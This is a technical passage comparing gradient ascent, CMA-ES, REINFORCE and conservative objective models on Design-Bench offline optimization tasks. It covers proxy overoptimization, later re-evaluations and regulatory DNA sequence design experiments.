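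Gradient ascent starts from the 128 best designs in the file and takes 200 steps up the slope of the learned model. CMA-ES repeatedly samples designs from a Gaussian distribution and refits it to the highest scorers. REINFORCE trains a distribution over designs with the score-function gradient. Neither CMA-ES nor REINFORCE uses the model's slope.

Each cell in the next table gives the true score of the best of the 128 designs, with the median in brackets, averaged over eight trials. A score of 1 matches the best design in the full collection, including the withheld designs. The medians for Hopper come from *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method in the last column.

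| Task | Best in file | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES | REINFORCE | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.98 (0.61) | 0.95 (0.54) | 0.95 (0.46) | 0.97 (0.50) |
| DNA binding, 10 letters | 0.47 | 0.66 (0.47) | 0.67 (0.48) | 0.66 (0.48) | 0.73 (0.47) |
| Ant robot's body | 0.57 | 0.29 (0.13) | 1.21 (−0.05) | 0.27 (0.14) | 0.94 (0.52) |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.88 | 0.87 (0.51) | 0.72 (0.68) | 0.56 (0.36) | 0.95 (0.89) |
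| Hopper controller | 1.00 | 1.04 (0.09) | 0.60 (−0.03) | −0.02 (−0.06) | 2.06 (0.38) |
| Neural network architecture | 0.44 | 0.43 (0.43) | 0.99 (0.59) | −1.90 (−1.90) | 0.46 (0.29) |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.52 (0.48) | 0.47 (0.38) | 0.48 (0.46) | 0.44 (0.39) |
| Drug molecule (ChEMBL) | 0.61 | 0.31 (−1.77) | 0.09 (−1.76) | 0.16 (−1.81) | 0.63 (0.63) |

The last two tasks don't have a true score because their oracle is a random forest trained on more data than the file contains. For the DNA tasks, the oracle looks up laboratory measurements, and for the remaining tasks it runs a simulation or trains the proposed network.

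Gradient ascent's best design beat REINFORCE's on seven of the eight tasks, though some of the gaps were no larger than the variation between trials. Its best design beat CMA-ES's on five tasks, and its median design beat CMA-ES's on only four. These results give little reason to avoid the reward gradient if the aim is a high true score, but they don't establish that it is better than a good sampling-based search.

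Overoptimization is clearest in the ant task. Gradient ascent started with a design that scored 0.57, and after 200 steps its best design scored 0.29. REINFORCE ended with nearly the same best and median scores without using the reward model's gradient, so access to that gradient can't be the whole cause. CMA-ES found the best ant, but its score varied widely between trials (standard deviation 0.73), and its typical design was worse than those of gradient ascent and REINFORCE.

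Both optimizers failed in other ways on the architecture task. Gradient ascent scored 0.43 in every trial, almost exactly the best score in the file, so it probably never meaningfully changed its starting designs. REINFORCE's designs all trained to 39.7% accuracy, while every network in the file reached at least 59%.

The methods didn't all optimize the same learned model. Gradient ascent used one network, while REINFORCE used an ensemble of networks that had passed a validation test. When gradient ascent used the average prediction of five networks instead, its best score rose from 0.29 to 0.45 for the ant and from 1.04 to 1.59 for the Hopper controller. These gains are larger than many of the gaps between optimizers.

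Trabucco and colleagues also found that gradient ascent was sensitive to how they normalized the designs and to the number of steps. They used 200 steps everywhere because they had no way to choose a better number without the true score.

### Training the model against its own optimizer

Conservative objective models change the proxy and keep the gradient. During training, the method repeatedly runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the unfinished model, starting from past designs. The designs it reaches are likely to be ones the model overrates. Training then lowers their predicted scores while still fitting the recorded ones:

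$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\text{file}}\big[(\hat r(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{ascent}}\big[\hat r(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{file}}\big[\hat r(x)\big]\Big).$$

The last term raises predictions on past designs so that the model doesn't underestimate everything. The researchers adjust $\alpha$ during training so that, on average, designs reached by ascent score at most a set margin above past designs. The margin is 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones, in standard deviations of the recorded scores. They prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$ and under strong assumptions about the network, the model doesn't on average overestimate designs reached by ascent.

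The final optimization also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region the training has covered. When Trabucco and colleagues plotted true score against steps, the score under plain gradient ascent rose but soon fell, while the score under the conservative model stayed high. Plain gradient ascent could do well if stopped at the right step, but finding that step requires the true score. Part of the conservative model's advantage in the table may therefore come from stopping after 50 steps instead of 200.

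Across seven tasks, including two that Design-Bench later dropped, the conservative method averaged 0.985. Gradient ascent on a five-network average came next with 0.852. Much of that lead comes from the Hopper controller task. Without it, the two averages fall to 0.81 and 0.73, and MINs, a method that generates designs for a requested score, averages about 0.80. Plain gradient ascent produced a better typical design than the conservative method on the superconductor and 8-letter DNA tasks, where the ordinary model is already good.

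The published comparison pairs conservative models only with gradient ascent. CMA-ES or REINFORCE might benefit just as much from a model that doesn't overrate unusual designs, so the results don't show that conservative models help pathwise optimizers more.

### Later re-evaluations

*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) leaves out four of these tasks. It excludes ChEMBL, Hopper and Superconductor because their oracles are inaccurate or noisy, and the architecture task because it requires too much computation. Hopper's oracle runs one simulation per controller, whereas the ant and D'Kitty oracles average the results of 16. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) uses the same four remaining tasks.

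On those four tasks, CMA-ES nearly matches the conservative model. The best designs average 0.90 for the conservative model, 0.89 for CMA-ES, 0.70 for gradient ascent and 0.61 for REINFORCE. The order is the same over all eight tasks, but CMA-ES averages 0.71, against 0.90 for the conservative model. Median designs average 0.59 for the conservative model, 0.42 for CMA-ES, 0.43 for gradient ascent and 0.36 for REINFORCE, so CMA-ES no longer leads gradient ascent. Most of its lead among the best designs comes from the ant task.

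*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) compares 25 methods on five tasks, still scoring each method by its best design. Its own method, UGTL, which learns to generate whole sequences of improving designs, had the best average rank, 3.1. The paper also notes that a final score doesn't show how the designs changed, so it adds mathematical test functions on which every intermediate point has a known value. Locating a turning point requires intermediate values like these.

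DNA design also provides curves of proxy and held-out scores, though the held-out score comes from a learned model, the oracle. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) optimizes sequences to strongly activate genes, using a proxy trained only on weaker sequences and an oracle trained on the full data. In one run on yeast, the paper's REINFORCE-based method, TACO, raised both scores until about iteration 80. The proxy score then jumped, while the oracle score spiked briefly and declined. With gradient ascent on data from human K562 cells, the proxy score rose throughout, while the score of the actual sequences rose sharply and then dropped. The curves come from different datasets, so they can't show which optimizer reached its turning point sooner.

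The researchers expected gradient ascent to produce sequences with falsely high proxy scores, so its good results surprised them. The table shows the oracle's score for the best sequences when the proxy was trained only on sequences below the 60th percentile.

| Cell type | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HepG2 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| K562 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| SK-N-SH | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

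Gradient ascent ranked first in one cell type and last in the other two. TACO also starts from a pretrained DNA model and receives extra rewards for known binding sites, so the optimizer alone doesn't explain its lead over gradient ascent.

The 8-letter DNA task could supply the divergence measurements these experiments lack. It has only 65,536 possible sequences, so an experimenter could score all of them with the learned model and look up the true binding strength of each. For any optimizer that outputs a probability for every sequence, the KL divergence from a starting distribution could be computed exactly by summing over all the sequences. The experimenter could also compute the curves for best-of-n and exponential tilting from the same scores, without sampling, and plot REINFORCE and a pathwise run beside them at every update.
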